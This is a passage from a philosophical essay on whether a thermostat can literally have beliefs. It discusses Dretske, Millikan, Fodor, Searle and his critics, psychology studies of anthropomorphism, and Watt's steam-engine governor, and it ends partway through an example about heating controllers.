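Dretske used the idea of function to explain how a state can be in error. If a doorbell with faulty wiring rings when nobody is outside, its ring carries no information about a visitor. Feser (2010), in a blog post on Dretske's theory, explains that we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what the bell is meant to indicate. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains how this applies to the thermostat. The strip represents the temperature because it indicates the temperature and its designer gave it that function. When the candle prevents the strip from indicating the room's temperature, the strip misrepresents it. So on Dretske's account a thermostat can be wrong, but only by a standard its designer set.

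Animals have no designer, so for them Dretske turned to learning. Stich describes a hungry rat in a box where pressing a bar brings food, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on. With training, that state comes to cause the pressing because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating the light. If something then triggers it when the light is off, the rat is wrong by a standard that comes from its own past. Dretske explains a child's mistake similarly. A child who has learned "bird" from examples and then calls an aeroplane a bird has a false belief, because the state that the aeroplane triggers developed to register birds.

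Something similar happened to the thermostat when its manufacturer connected the strip to the switch because of what the strip indicates. But using the thermostat has not changed that connection. On Dretske's account, then, a thermostat represents the temperature but has no beliefs.

Stich's main objection is that functions are too vague to determine what a state represents. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich's other example is a dog called Fido, whose master, Clyde, fumbles with the lock and beats him when drunk. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that makes him hide could represent a sound, a drunken Clyde or a coming beating. Stich admits he has no idea how to choose.

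It is easier to find out what the thermostat's states are about than what Fido's are about, because we can ask the people who made it. But they may not have decided, since a firm could sell thermostats for years without settling the question. Suppose the makers of the textbook author's thermostat meant it to register the temperature of the air beside it. Then it was right on the evenings he baked, and the mistake was his for putting the ovens where he did. If they meant it to register the temperature of the whole house, it was wrong on those evenings.

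It can also be unclear whether a state indicates something at all. Stich imagines birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroys look the same but taste fine. The bird's state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but can only indicate "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. Between these areas, viceroys thin out gradually, and no point marks the change. When a bird there avoids a rare viceroy, nothing seems to settle whether it has made a mistake. Similarly, a thermostat behind an oven that the family uses once a year indicates the temperature of the house, except when the oven is on. If they bake every night, it doesn't indicate the house's temperature, and no particular number of uses marks the change.

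In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails. A device can have the function without the correlation. If a smoke alarm goes off for toast ten times as often as for fire, it doesn't indicate fire by Dretske's definition, but its function is still to warn of fire.

Dretske recognised that the simplest organisms raise the same difficulty as the candle. Feser mentions Dretske's example of marine bacteria that steer by the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them downwards, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Either they misrepresented where the safe water was, or they correctly represented the nearby magnetic field, which led away from safe water. Dretske again appealed to learning. If a creature keeps picking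 up new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could be about instead of the thing itself. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued that learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation either. Either way, the remedy doesn't apply to the thermostat, because it has one sign of warmth and never learns another.

The thermostat's borrowed standard can account for errors that are constant and always the same. Suppose the factory prints every dial three degrees out, so that thermostats set to 20 °C always keep rooms at 17. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this kind of error. In her example, objects may have no colours, in which case our experience misrepresents them every time. If what a state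 means depends on what it has regularly responded to, it is hard to see how it could have been wrong from the start. A thermostat can be wrong from the start because its makers knew what they wanted it to do before they built it.

### Millikan on use and history

Millikan starts from how the rest of a system uses a state and pays less attention to what causes it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes the general idea that a representation is a state whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and that it represents those conditions.

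In the thermostat, the open switch keeps the furnace off. This serves the thermostat's purpose if the room is warm enough, but a hot strip by itself is no reason to turn off the heat. So the open switch represents the room as warm enough, and that representation is false when the child holds up the candle. This finally gives us a reason to say that the switch represents the temperature of the room rather than that of the strip or the air beside it. The account also works for the smoke alarm, because what the alarm represents depends on when running out of the house would be the right thing to do, however often the alarm is wrong.

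This account may make the thermostat's state false in too many cases, though. Suppose the room has reached 21 °C, but someone has just opened all the windows and it will soon be freezing. Turning off the furnace now is a mistake. If the state represents whatever would have to be true for the action to succeed, it is false in this case too, and it seems to be partly about the windows. Avoiding this requires limiting the content to the temperature at that moment, and the limit probably has to come from the job that the makers gave the strip.

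For animals, Millikan takes the standard from the history of selection. A state's function is what similar states did in the creature's ancestors that helped them survive and reproduce. A thermostat's function comes from its makers. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* uses the term "derived function" for a function that a thing gets from whatever produced it, and stresses that a thing may be unable to perform its function. If a worker fits the strip the wrong way round, the thermostat will light the furnace in a hot room and so fail at its function, which is still to keep the room comfortable.

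Millikan's account helps McCarthy, whose own criteria gave him little support for saying that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold. On her account, cutting the wires doesn't change what the makers built the thermostat to do. Thermostats even have something like ancestors, because manufacturers copied the models that kept rooms comfortable and dropped many that didn't. A defender could therefore take the standard from that record instead of from the makers' intentions.

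A thought experiment by Davidson poses a problem for any account that makes content depend on the past. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate talks and acts just like the original, but he has no history, so on such an account his thoughts seem to be about nothing. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, an online essay, lists the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Papineau among the targets, because they make content depend partly on functions, which many people think depend on history.

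Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together a duplicate of the reference thermostat, which lands against the wires of a heater in a shed and keeps the shed near 20 °C. If a spark warms its strip, the heater goes off in the cold, but the thermostat has not made a mistake, because nobody gave it a purpose. Most people would probably accept this about the scrapyard thermostat but not about the man. If so, they are judging ordinary thermostats by what people built them to do, and they think a man's thoughts can be true or false even if nobody made him for a purpose.

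### Believing without concepts

None of these accounts gives the thermostat the concept of a room. McCarthy thought it didn't need one, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

The best reply to McCarthy is to ask why we should use the sentence "The room is too cold" for the thermostat's state at all. Someone who believes that the room is too cold can use the same concepts to think that the soup is cold or that the room is dark. The thermostat can't recombine anything, so "It's too cold here" or "More heat!" would label its state just as well. McCarthy's defenders could answer that a state can have a definite content without having parts that match the words. For example, a boat flies a single flag to mean that it has a diver in the water and others should keep clear. No part of the flag stands for the diver, yet the message is specific, and it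 is false if everybody is on deck. But the flag means this because sailors agreed on a code, and the thermostat's nearest equivalent is, once again, what its makers had in mind.

Davidson asked for much more, holding that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, which includes understanding that one could be mistaken. In his example, a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket but finds it empty is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. When the child takes the candle away, the thermostat's strip cools, and at 19 °C the switch closes again. The same thing would happen if a hot room had cooled down, and nothing in the thermostat registers that it was wrong a few minutes ago.

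Davidson thought that only creatures with language could meet his demand that a believer understand what it is to be mistaken. The best reason to resist this demand is that it rules out dogs and babies as well as thermostats. A dog barking up the wrong tree is surely wrong about where the cat is, even if it has no concept of being wrong. McCarthy had already allowed for machines that have beliefs but no beliefs about beliefs. Still, this reply supports belief in dogs better than belief in thermostats. A dog that finds no scent may look elsewhere, so its mistake affects what it does next, whereas a thermostat does the same thing after a mistake as after a correct reading.

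The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted a lower threshold, one that dogs could pass. His *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) answers a slippery-slope objection to his theory of mind, which explains behaviour by representations in the head. According to Silvers's *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), the worry was that without a principled line we would have no good reason to deny such representations even to paper clips. Fodor drew the line according to which properties a creature can respond to. Some properties, such as brightness and temperature, figure in laws of nature, but many, such as being a crumpled shirt, don't. Fodor thought that a creature that responds selectively to a property that doesn't figure in laws of nature must be representing it.

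The reference thermostat falls below this threshold because it responds to temperature, which is a lawful property. Being too hot for the people in the room may not be a lawful property, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that. Dennett's improved thermostat would pass once its eye could recognize huddled, shivering people. Bennett could also start to take belief talk seriously at about that point.

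Silvers thought that counterexamples left Fodor's arguments inconclusive. A vending machine illustrates the difficulty. It accepts quarters and rejects most other things, and no law of nature is about quarters, so it seems to pass a test meant to exclude simple devices. Fodor could say that it really responds to weight and diameter, which do figure in laws, and that a metal disc of the right size would fool it. But a creature that recognises crumpled shirts relies on light, edges and shadows, and a good enough picture would fool it too. We would already need to know which of them has representations before we could say that the creature responds to the shirt while the machine responds only to the weight.

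## Deciding whether the ascription is literal: Searle's objection and the replies

Searle thought we already know that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He would have started from that knowledge and concluded that any theory of representation that implies otherwise has failed, however coherent it is.

### Where the thermostat comes in

Searle argued in his 1980 article against "strong AI", his name for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

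Some critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and still not understand. He added that this defence would give his stomach a mind too, because anyone can describe digestion as information processing. He argued that a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from other things, and that the distinction can't depend on the observer, or people could treat hurricanes as mental if they wished. He cited McCarthy's thermostat as a sign that people in AI no longer made this distinction.

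Searle's argument about the thermostat is therefore independent of the Chinese room argument. A bimetal thermostat runs no program, so an argument about what programs can't do doesn't apply to it. And someone who thinks a computer could understand Chinese can still agree with Searle about the "hunk of metal on the wall".

Searle was interested only in the literal claim. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that computers understand in exactly the same sense as people, and he liked their frankness. He thought there would be nothing to discuss if they had meant the sense in which an automatic door "understands" its photoelectric cell. He thought McCarthy was just as frank. In a later anecdote, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, Searle asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that it was too hot "in here", that it was too cold,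 and that it was just right. Searle told this as a joke, but a belief about "in here" assumes less than one about "the room", the phrase in McCarthy's paper, and so suits the thermostat better.

### A fact that any theory must respect

Searle said he would assert his main claim without argument. He wrote that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He held that a theory is false if it denies this.

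Testing a theory against clear cases is normal, and Dennett did it too when he looked for a way to deny beliefs to his lectern. The dispute is about whether the thermostat is a clear case, and whether later knowledge could overturn our verdict on it.

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, thought it could. In his commentary, he imagined an earlier biologist saying that the study of life starts with the fact that humans have it and locomotives don't. Modern biologists, he said, explain living things in terms of energy and information, and don't need the notion of "alive". He expected "believe" to become unnecessary too. As a joke, he quoted a journal from 2063 that measures belief on a scale, with stones near zero, thermostats at 0.52 and the highest human score so far at 67.9.

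Minsky's comparison gives little support to the claim that thermostats have beliefs. Biologists may have stopped needing the word "alive", but they didn't conclude that locomotives are slightly alive. If psychologists stop using the word "belief", they won't be saying that thermostats have beliefs either. Searle similarly wrote that even if some future science puts people and thermostats on one scale, people will still have beliefs and thermostats won't under our present concept of belief.

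The psychologist John Marshall compared Searle's datum to the common-sense view that tables are solid, which physics has overturned. Searle replied that physicists discovered something new about the inside of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. This is a good reply as far as the thermostat's insides go, but a verdict can also change because we learn more about the category. Whalers knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, yet many people still called whales fish until they changed their minds about what makes something a fish. Similarly, a discovery about human belief could change our verdict on the thermostat even if we learned nothing new about thermostats.

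Marshall also pointed out that people haven't always agreed on the facts Searle started from. Searle thought it obvious that dogs have mental states, but Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, held that animals don't know what they hear and that they move as a clock's wheels do when the weight pulls them.

In *Intrinsic Intentionality*, his response to the commentaries, Searle said that to establish that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the sense that he does, we would have to find, for example, that by some miracle they have nervous systems capable of supporting mental states. He therefore treated their lack of beliefs as an empirical fact that evidence could overturn, like the fact that he speaks no Chinese. He also allowed that Martians might have minds made of something other than neurons, and the abstract of his original article requires only that a mechanism have causal powers equal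 to the brain's.

Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states, so we can't inspect a device for the relevant powers. The psychologist E. W. Menzel asked what Searle would say about an earthworm. Searle's test gives no clear answer, because a worm has some of what a brain has and nobody knows which parts matter. The thermostat is an easier case because it has no nervous system. Only someone who already thinks that belief depends on what a state does, whatever it is made of, would expect a thermostat to have the right powers.

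Searle's datum is some evidence, since very few people would say on reflection that a thermostat has beliefs like theirs. But it is stronger evidence against the bold verdict than against the cautious one. A man with a single penny in his pocket has money, but saying so would mislead hearers, who would expect him to be able to buy something. They might well want to say that he has no money. A defender of the cautious verdict can explain our reluctance about the thermostat in the same way. Our reluctance alone therefore can't show that the thermostat lacks even minimal beliefs, though this explanation doesn't show that it has any.

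### Anxious, dogmatic and superstitious beliefs

Searle then asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs. Such beliefs would have direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction (what must be the case for a belief to be true). They could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat "is not a candidate" for such beliefs.

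He didn't go through the list item by item, but we can, with a dog for comparison:

| Feature | A person who thinks the room is cold | A dog that thinks there is food in the bag | The reference thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | The belief ought to match the room | The belief ought to match the bag | The strip follows the temperature, but a mismatch is a mistake only by its makers' standard |
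| Propositional content | That the room is cold | Roughly, that there is food in the bag | Several sentences fit equally well |
| Conditions of satisfaction | The room is cold | There is food in the bag | They depend on which sentence we choose |
| Strong or weak | Yes | Probably, since it may give up soon or keep looking | No |
| Nervous or secure | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Dogmatic or superstitious | Yes | Doubtful | No |

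Searle thought it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, so he can't have required every item. The last two rows describe what a complicated believer may be like, but a thing could surely believe something without being able to worry about it. McCarthy had said in advance that he wouldn't answer objections based on such features.

The row about strength is harder to dismiss. The strip bends further at 10 °C than at 18 °C, but if the thermostat has a belief, the extra bending makes it a belief that the room is colder, not a stronger belief that it is cold. A person who is only fairly sure that the room is cold will check a thermometer or ask somebody else, and may end up more or less sure. Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to this. Defenders of the ascription could reply that a simple believer might be fully certain of everything, but then nothing would distinguish its certainty from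 a reflex.

Searle may also have thought that beliefs require consciousness. Grover Maxwell, a philosopher of science who agreed with him, quoted an earlier paper in which Searle said that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, while admitting that he didn't know how to demonstrate this. If Searle was right, a thermostat has no beliefs unless it is conscious. But his 1980 argument doesn't establish this link between intentional states and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who reject this link could allow for understanding without consciousness, or for a robot that has a dog's consciousness and beliefs but understands no language.

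Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, objected that nobody can tell who or what else is conscious. If we used consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people do, and we don't. Searle had already answered a similar point by saying that the problem was what we ascribe to other people, not how we know they have it. The distinction is fair, but he still needed some way of knowing that the thermostat lacks what people have.

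Searle chose to assert without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, but he gave an argument that applies to them when he discussed animals. He said that we ascribe mental states to dogs for roughly two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and they are made of stuff like ours. He also said that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would ascribe mental states to it until we found that we could explain its behaviour without them. The thermostat meets neither condition, since a rule about 19 and 21 °C explains everything it does and it is made of brass and steel. This argument is close to Bennett's and has the same gap, since showing that an ascription is unnecessary doesn't show that it is false.

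### Telephones and light switches

Searle also argued that if McCarthy were right, strong AI would be useless as a science of the mind. Most of the other machines in the room would have beliefs too, including the telephone, the tape recorder, the adding machine and the light switch. Searle wrote that we wanted to know what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and a theory on which minds are everywhere can't explain that difference.

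McCarthy called this a misunderstanding. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he denied holding the "pantheistic" notion that telephones, light switches and calculators all believe things. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system and the beliefs satisfy axioms like his. He said thermostats are "sometimes" such systems. His original sentence was about most machines capable of solving problems, but Searle restated it as being about most of the machines in the room.

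McCarthy's criteria do exclude the light switch, even though we could say that a switch in the up position believes someone wants the light on. The switch is up only because somebody pushed it, and it does nothing to detect what anyone wants.

The telephone is a harder case. When a call comes in, an old-fashioned telephone rings until someone lifts the receiver or the caller gives up. We could say that it believes somebody is calling, has the goal of letting its owner know, and stops when it has done so. Strictly speaking, the telephone exchange starts and stops the ringing, and the telephone is only a bell, so the exchange would be the believer. But it is hard to see why McCarthy should accept that the thermostat has beliefs and deny that the exchange does. His criteria don't imply that everything has a mind, but they probably count more devices as believers than he wanted to defend.

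Even if a great many things had beliefs, Searle's conclusion wouldn't follow. Everything around us has mass, but physicists can still explain how a planet differs from a pebble. Minsky makes the same point with his joke about a scale on which people are "comfortably separated from the thermostats", since a good theory could explain what separates them. He doubted that a single number would help much, though, because different parts of a mind do different things.

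McCarthy's reply has another weakness. He made the ascription depend on what "someone" knows, and Searle had said that the difference between minds and other things must not depend on the observer. A householder may understand the thermostat best by ascribing beliefs to it, while an engineer has no need to do so. McCarthy can say that this affects only whether the ascription is useful, but he would still have to explain what makes it true.

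### Whose purposes?

In the original article, Searle explained why people talk about thermostats this way. Our tools, he said, are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally apply to them the words we use for ourselves. In his response, he developed this into a distinction between intrinsic intentionality and observer-relative ascriptions of intentionality. Intrinsic intentionality is the aboutness of actual mental states, such as Jimmy Carter's belief that he can win the election. An observer-relative ascription credits aboutness to something that has no mental states. For example, the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining only because people use it to mean that.

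Searle thought McCarthy had confused literal ascriptions of belief with figurative ones. He wrote that we say the thermostat has beliefs because we designed it to do a job that we would otherwise do on the basis of our own beliefs and desires, not because we suppose it has a mental life like ours.

Searle's diagnosis is quite convincing for the thermostat, because before there were thermostats somebody had to notice that the house was cold and tend the fire. It is less convincing in general, because people also talk this way about things nobody designed, like Dennett's cautious apple trees. And explaining why people say something doesn't show that it is false. Searle assumes from the start that thermostats have no mental life, so his diagnosis can't support that claim.

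An ascription can be observer-relative and still be literal. "Es regnet" literally means that it is raining, even though its meaning depends entirely on German speakers. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a book that really is about Paris, whereas an iceberg isn't about anything. The thermostat's switch could literally represent the room as too cold, as a petrol gauge literally represents the tank as empty. Schweizer calls it reasonable to say that the switching element "represents" something, if all we want is a convenient description of the system.

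But nobody thinks that the book has beliefs about Paris. The word "represents" applies to books, gauges and people alike, while "believes" normally applies only to whoever does the representing. So Searle's distinction allows that the thermostat may literally represent things, but anyone who claims that it literally believes them has to show that it is more like the reader than the book.

John Haugeland, Dennett's co-author, offered a way to do this in his own commentary on Searle. He distinguished original from derivative intentionality, and thought that a system has the original kind if its "semantic activity" is rich enough. Semantic activity is, roughly, what a system does with its meaningful states in ways that fit their meaning. A book does nothing with its sentences, whereas a person who reads that the museum closes on Mondays goes on Tuesday. The thermostat has more semantic activity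 than the book, because its state changes with the temperature and leads to suitable action, but this activity is hardly rich.

Searle answered that his car engine has no intentionality despite being active in all sorts of rich ways, while a human infant has it despite doing rather little. The engine is a weak example because its activity can be complicated without making sense as activity about anything. The infant is a better example, although even a newborn acts in a way that fits its situation when it turns its head to feed.

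The brain researcher Donald Walter used the thermostat against Searle. His commentary, "The thermostat and the philosophy professor", is a dialogue that takes Searle's lines from his article. Searle says it is absurd to think that a man and some water pipes could together understand Chinese when neither does alone. Walter answers that neither a bimetal strip nor a furnace keeps the temperature within limits by itself, but the two together do. He adds that neither of Searle's retinas sees on its own.

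Walter was right that a whole can do what none of its parts can. Searle accepted this for brains, so his objection can't have rested only on denying it. We can check with a thermometer that the strip and furnace together control the temperature, but no similar check tells us whether together they believe anything. If they do, Walter's point is awkward for McCarthy, because the believer would be the entire heating system, not the thermostat on the wall.

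### Dennett on nature's artefacts

Dennett attacked the distinction itself. He argued that people's intentionality is derived too, and that it comes from natural selection.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen until then. To protect the capsule, he builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots that have plans of their own. The builder can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to work out its own plans. According to Searle, the robot's states are about things only because of its builder's purposes. But biologists can similarly describe human beings as machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derivative, our origin makes our intentionality derivative too.

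Dennett's other example was a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which its mechanism can't distinguish from quarters. Accepting a quarter now counts as a mistake, whereas accepting a quarter-balboa would have been the mistake in the United States. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett thought the owners' wishes made the difference. He held that we can settle what an animal's states are about, and when they are wrong, only by asking what natural selection designed the animal to do.

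Bennett doubted this, although he too rejected the idea that an animal's beliefs are facts about the animal alone. He asked how people could have ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. This objection is not decisive, since people also talked about gold for centuries without knowing what makes it gold. He had two better objections. One is that an animal can't acquire a new evolutionary past, whereas an owner can change his mind about what a machine is for. The other is that a vending machine is so simple that we can say it makes no errors, so it doesn't matter if we would need the owner's wishes to find them.

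Bennett also explained how to find an animal's errors without knowing its history. Suppose an animal snaps up flies, and sometimes a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind blows past. It might think each time that it is getting a fly, or only that it is getting something small and dark. We can decide between these by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of getting flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

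When a child holds a candle under a thermostat, its behaviour can't tell us whether its state is about the room or the metal strip, because it has no other way of dealing with warm rooms that we could compare. We have to ask what its makers wanted. So there is a real difference between the thermostat and an animal, whose own behaviour gives us grounds for calling it mistaken. Bennett can explain this difference without claiming that anything has intrinsic intentionality.

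If Dennett is right that human intentionality is itself derived from natural selection, Searle can't rule out the thermostat just because its purposes come from somewhere else. But that wouldn't show that the thermostat has beliefs, since the German sentence "Es regnet" also gets its meaning from people and believes nothing. Searle could also reply that natural selection has no intentions, so people can't have derived their intentionality from it.

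### Is it the same word?

William Smythe, a psychologist who also commented on Searle, noted that programmers may say a statistics program "wants" to make its errors small and "believes" it has found the best fit. Often this is just shop talk, but some speakers mean it literally. Whether they are justified depends partly on how people extend words to new cases.

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor defended the literal reading for many simple systems. Biologists now write that plants choose, fruit flies decide and neurons expect things. Critics call this nonsense, metaphor or a new technical sense of the words. Figdor argued that the scientists usually use these words literally, in their ordinary sense, and that the human case shouldn't set the standard for everything else. Part of her evidence is that some mathematical models developed for people were later found to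 fit other organisms.

In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, for example, evidence for one option over another builds up like this:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the running total of evidence, v is its average rate of growth, and s dW is random noise. A decision occurs when x reaches one of two limits. The model accounts for how long people take to make quick judgements and how often they make mistakes. It also fits fruit flies, which take longer to choose between two strengths of a smell when the strengths are close. If "decides", when applied to people, refers to the process that this model describes, Figdor can say that it refers to the same process when applied to flies.

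Figdor's argument does not by itself show that thermostats literally have beliefs. The reference thermostat has two limits, but it doesn't collect evidence on the way to them, and it closes its switch at 19 °C however quickly or slowly the room got there. A feedback model fits it better. Such a model also fits the human body, which stays near 37 °C by sweating and shivering, but it isn't a model of belief, since a sleeping person's temperature stays steady without her believing anything about it. The shared model is a reason to say that people and thermostats both literally regulate temperature. To show that both literally have beliefs, an argument like Figdor's would need a successful scientific model of believing that also fits thermostats.

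By contrast, the fictionalist Adam Toon argued in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) that when we speak of beliefs inside people's heads, we use a metaphor drawn from things outside the head, such as written notes. On his view, the metaphor is useful, and some uses are apt while others aren't, but people don't literally carry inner records of what they think.

If fictionalism about belief is right, Searle is correct that the thermostat doesn't literally have beliefs, but wrong to contrast it with people, who don't either. The ascription could have the same sense in both cases without being strictly true in either. A fictionalist would still have to explain why the metaphor works so much better for a neighbour than for a thermostat. The explanation would probably resemble Dennett's or Bennett's, with "apt" in place of "true".

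### What people mean when they say it

Searle and his critics often appealed to what people would say, and psychologists have tested this. The results suggest that people use mental words very readily, and that this alone is little evidence of whether they mean them literally.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, that chased, fought and hid. Presumably none of them thought a triangle could really be angry.

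Susan Fussell, Sara Kiesler and colleagues (2008) looked for this gap in *How People Anthropomorphize Robots*. Their participants read the transcript of a health interview that either a robot or a person had conducted, then summarised it in their own words. The summaries described the robot in very human terms, but when participants later answered general questions about robot interviewers, they mostly denied that robots have moods, attitudes and feelings. A householder who says that the thermostat thinks it's warm might well deny that it thinks if someone asked whether she meant it.

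Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, created 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. For each story, people moved a slider between a mechanical explanation and a mental one. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation. But the slider measures which explanation sounds more plausible, and someone could prefer the mental one as a convenient summary without taking it literally.

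The mental word we ask about also matters. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist who replied to Searle in 1980, said it hardly bothered him to hear that a computer knows something. It bothered him a little more to hear that it believes something, and much more to hear that it feels love, rage or pain. Bryce Huebner (2010) found a similar difference in *Commonsense Concepts of Phenomenal Consciousness*. He described characters with a human or robot body and a human brain or computer, and asked people whether each believed that two plus two is four and whether it could feel pain. People were about as willing to ascribe the belief to the robot as to the human, but much less willing to ascribe pain to the robot.

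Huebner's result is evidence against the idea that ordinary speakers reserve "believes" for things that can feel, as Searle's link between belief and consciousness would suggest. But Huebner's robot behaved just like a person, so the result is not evidence that speakers would extend the word to thermostats.

People seem more likely to attribute minds to household devices that behave unpredictably. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) found that people whose computers went wrong more often were more inclined to say that the machines seemed to have minds of their own. People also saw more of a mind in gadgets described as unpredictable. A working thermostat is very predictable, so people have little reason to talk about its mind unless the house is cold and they can't tell why.

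## Applying the tests to better controllers

Engineers have long built controllers that do better than a bimetal strip. Most simply keep the room steadier, which leaves even less behavior to explain. But some use inner states that the reference thermostat lacks, and those states may be better candidates for beliefs. The reference thermostat's own states are weak candidates. Belief talk predicts what the thermostat does, but so does a rule about 19 and 21 °C, and its states are about the room only because somebody made it to heat rooms.

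### The steam-engine governor

The thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, while James Watt's governor for steam engines continuously makes smaller adjustments. The engine turns a flywheel, and the flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

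Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations for an engine that has settled at a steady speed ω:

- cos ψ = G / k
- n²ω² = g / (l cos ψ)

Here ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, G is the load on the engine, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity, and k and n are constants of the machine. Together the equations imply that the steady speed varies as 1/√G. If a mill owner connects more looms and raises the load by 21%, the engine slows by about 9% and stays at that lower speed. The engine needs more steam to drive the added looms, but the valve opens further only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine runs slower.

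In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that Watt's governor represents nothing, and that it might be a better model of the mind than a computer. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates the change in steam pressure, adjusts the valve and starts again. He thought it tempting but misleading to say that the angle of the arms on Watt's governor represents the engine's speed. He said that explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a mere correlation between angle and speed wouldn't amount to one. He added that even the correlation is imperfect, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. His deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation.

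Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered each point. In his view, a representation is a state that carries information about something for a user that acts on it. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use. An explanation can rely on representation without using the word, and Bechtel thought van Gelder's did. Because of the lag, the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, but any account of representation has to allow for mistakes. A representation can also help to change the thing it represents.

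Bechtel's answers about the lag and the mutual influence are convincing. But he sets a low standard for representation and grants that the governor's representations are "very low-level". The thermostat's strip meets the same standard, since it carries information about temperature for the switch. The equations also raise a difficulty he doesn't discuss. When the engine is running steadily, the angle depends on the load as directly as on the speed, because cos ψ = G/k. Opening the valve wider is the right response to both a heavy load and a low speed, so we can't tell from the valve's response which of them the angle stands for.

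*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) offers another explanation of why people resist calling the angle a representation, which is that the governor's parts all act on one another by force. If that explains the resistance, the thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having representations than the governor. Its switch doesn't push the furnace, and the small current it controls could just as well travel along a different wire or start a different machine.

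Baltieri and his co-authors took the opposite approach from van Gelder and described the governor as an agent that makes inferences. Their imaginary agent observes the angle of the arms, expects an angle ψ₀ and acts to reduce the difference. After they assume, among other things, that its estimate settles on ψ₀ almost at once, the equation for its action becomes

rate of change = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀)

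where I measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed. This is also the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady value. The same line of mathematics can therefore describe a valve letting in less steam or an agent correcting an error in its predictions.

Baltieri and colleagues did not conclude that governors make inferences. They called it a "category mistake" to look for the agent's model inside the governor, because whoever describes the machine chooses the model's uncertainties and some of its parameters. They noted that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They also compared talk of the governor's inferences to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. If almost anything can be described as an inferring agent, then being able to describe the governor that way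 is no evidence that it has beliefs.

### Adding up past errors

A heating controller can have the same weakness as the governor. Suppose a house loses 150 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and its controller supplies 1,500 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at about 18.6 °C, where the heat supplied equals the heat lost. When it is −5 °C outside, the room settles at about 17.7 °C. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the heater would be off at that temperature.

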